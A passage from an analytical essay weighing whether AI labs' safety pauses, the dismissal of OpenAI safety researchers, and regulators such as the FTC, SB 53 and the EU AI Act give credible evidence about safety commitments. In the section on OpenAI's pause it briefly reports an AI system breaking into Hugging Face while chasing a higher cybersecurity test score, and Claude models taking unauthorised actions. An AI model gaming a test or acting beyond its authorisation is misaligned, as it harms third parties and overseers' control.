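| Pretraining of its next model, 2026 | At least six weeks, from November to January | The share prospectus, then Amodei's essay |

Anthropic's 2022 delay probably cost the most. The company had a chatbot ready about three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but held it back for more safety tests. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision cost the company billions of dollars, and reports that many people concerned with AI safety took it as a sign that Anthropic put safety first. It was a good signal in Spence's sense, because a start-up of about 50 people that cared only about fame and money would have released the product. But Anthropic had no public shareholders then, and nobody knew how popular chatbots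 would be.

In 2025 staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons, and Amodei ordered more tests while he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at over $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that after almost a week the team judged the model less dangerous than it had feared. The delay was short, but the company acted on a staff concern despite commercial pressure, as the old policy was meant to ensure.

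On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", but that the industry had to slow down. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It would use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and could extend the delay if progress disappointed. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

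Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the next model starts late but with better methods. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, which wants governments to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown, so he was likely to consider six weeks too short.

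Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's measures. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. If the company did this throughout the period when AI comes to automate AI research, he estimates, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find a 37-day delay to superintelligence. They also used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so the two results are hardly independent.

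Amodei, by contrast, called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. He and Lifland can both be right, since a company can lose a good part of its lead through a delay that hardly changes when the industry as a whole reaches a dangerous capability. And if the six weeks do stop somebody stealing the model, that benefit won't appear in a forecast of capabilities.

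The delay is nevertheless a weak signal of sincerity. Preventing model theft protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so a company with no interest in safety would also have reason to wait. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company had disclosed the delay before the announcement, in the prospectus it filed in October. That disclosure gives outsiders some reason to believe the delay happened, because a company can face legal action over a false statement to investors.

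Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, so the delay clearly didn't frighten investors. But the rise doesn't show what they thought of the delay, or that it cost the company nothing. The German investor page *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists other likely causes, including the share's entry into global MSCI indexes, which obliges some funds to buy it, and rumours of high November revenue.

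Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, as Tech Trenches complains, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to start. An outside evaluator working inside the company could check the date and judge the safeguards. Anthropic has begun to admit such evaluators, and METR spent part of the autumn there. However, the blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the employee-level access it promised, partly because both companies have trade secrets to protect.

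OpenAI has also paused model training. Sam Altman said it was forced to by a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An AI system had broken in while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nearly any company would pause after a public embarrassment, so this pause reveals less about OpenAI than an earlier one would have. The same goes for the training that Anthropic suspended after its models took unauthorised actions, most of which has resumed, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The old pause pledge was an attempt to make pauses predictable, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

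### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

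The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Each account is plausible. Companies have secrets that an employee should not pass even to a trusted evaluator, and METR's staff do not work for OpenAI. OpenAI has also tolerated blunt public criticism of the race it is in. Axios quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, comparing the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. On the other side, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman had promised only weeks earlier to let independent evaluators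 into OpenAI. That access is of little use if the staff who know most are afraid to talk to the evaluators.

The costly-signal test doesn't settle the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. The dismissals were bound to embarrass the company, so it presumably thought it had a strong reason, but that reason could have been either a serious leak or a wish to stop further disclosures. The researchers didn't choose to lose their jobs, so losing them isn't a signal of their sincerity, though publicly disputing a former employer's account is risky. Better evidence would be the wording of the rules they allegedly broke, METR's account of what it received, and how OpenAI has treated employees who shared similar information for reasons unrelated to safety.

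Even if OpenAI is entirely right, the dismissals make insiders a poorer source of evidence. The dispute was about information, and outsiders mainly need information, such as whether a test was skipped or a safeguard failed. Gao's warning is an opinion, and a company loses little by letting staff express opinions.

Employees' silence could be much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong if they are afraid to speak. Suppose that ten employees would know of any serious problem, and that each would independently have a 20% chance of telling outsiders. At least one would speak 89% of the time. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance of a problem would lower that estimate to about 10% after hearing nothing. If fear cut each employee's chance of speaking to 5%, at least one would speak only 40% of the time, and silence would lower the observer's estimate only to about 37%.

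Anthropic has also faced public dissent. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, some arguing that it has pushed the industry towards AI that builds its own successors. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. In version 3.0 the company promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Former employees can check whether the company keeps that promise, and Coxon's speech is consistent with it.

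### What outsiders could enforce

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed in October that it had demanded documents from both companies, reportedly on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC could compare a company's factual claims to its customers with its internal records, which no outside auditor has done. It would have more trouble with a promise, because a company that meant its promise and later changed its mind has not obviously deceived anybody.

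The inquiry concerns consumers, so it is unlikely to cover the Pentagon's use of a model. It might involve military work indirectly if a company had misled the public about its contract terms, but the evidence would often be classified. The FTC is also part of the administration that blacklisted Anthropic, so a finding against Anthropic alone would raise suspicions of reprisal. The FTC's decision to investigate OpenAI, a Pentagon supplier, is some evidence that the inquiry is not a reprisal.

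Outside auditors with access to internal records might be able to check safety commitments, such as whether a company ran the tests it had promised or started training on the day it said it would. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

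The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has told those auditors what to look for. The announced steps concern controls inside the companies, and there is no sign that auditors will see classified deployments. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection supply the Pentagon's classified networks but are not among the six companies.

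California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has more force than the Accord. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. The duty to justify changes is aimed at the kind of silent weakening that Zhu counted. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who report certain dangers. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

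Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. thezvi objects that the company has written one submission for the law and another "for real". An innocent explanation is that a company would promise less if it risked a fine for every sentence, so the voluntary document may be more ambitious. But the separation also means that the state is unlikely to treat most of the Responsible Scaling Policy's promises as binding.

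SB 53 hardly covers military use. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", which is nearly the same activity that the any-lawful-use clause permits.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the models' risks. Companies that sign its code of practice must give the EU's AI Office a written safety framework, but the public may see only a summary. The office can therefore check commitments that the public can't. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A model that the public also uses is still covered by the rules on general-purpose models, so European regulators could examine how OpenAI tests it but not how an army uses it.

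Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes as a national version of the California and New York rules, one that would permanently override state law. The bill would not require developers to bring catastrophic risk below any particular level, so a company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

These rules could expose a false factual claim or a broken testing commitment, but they help little with red lines, and most of what the public knows about those has come from lawsuits.
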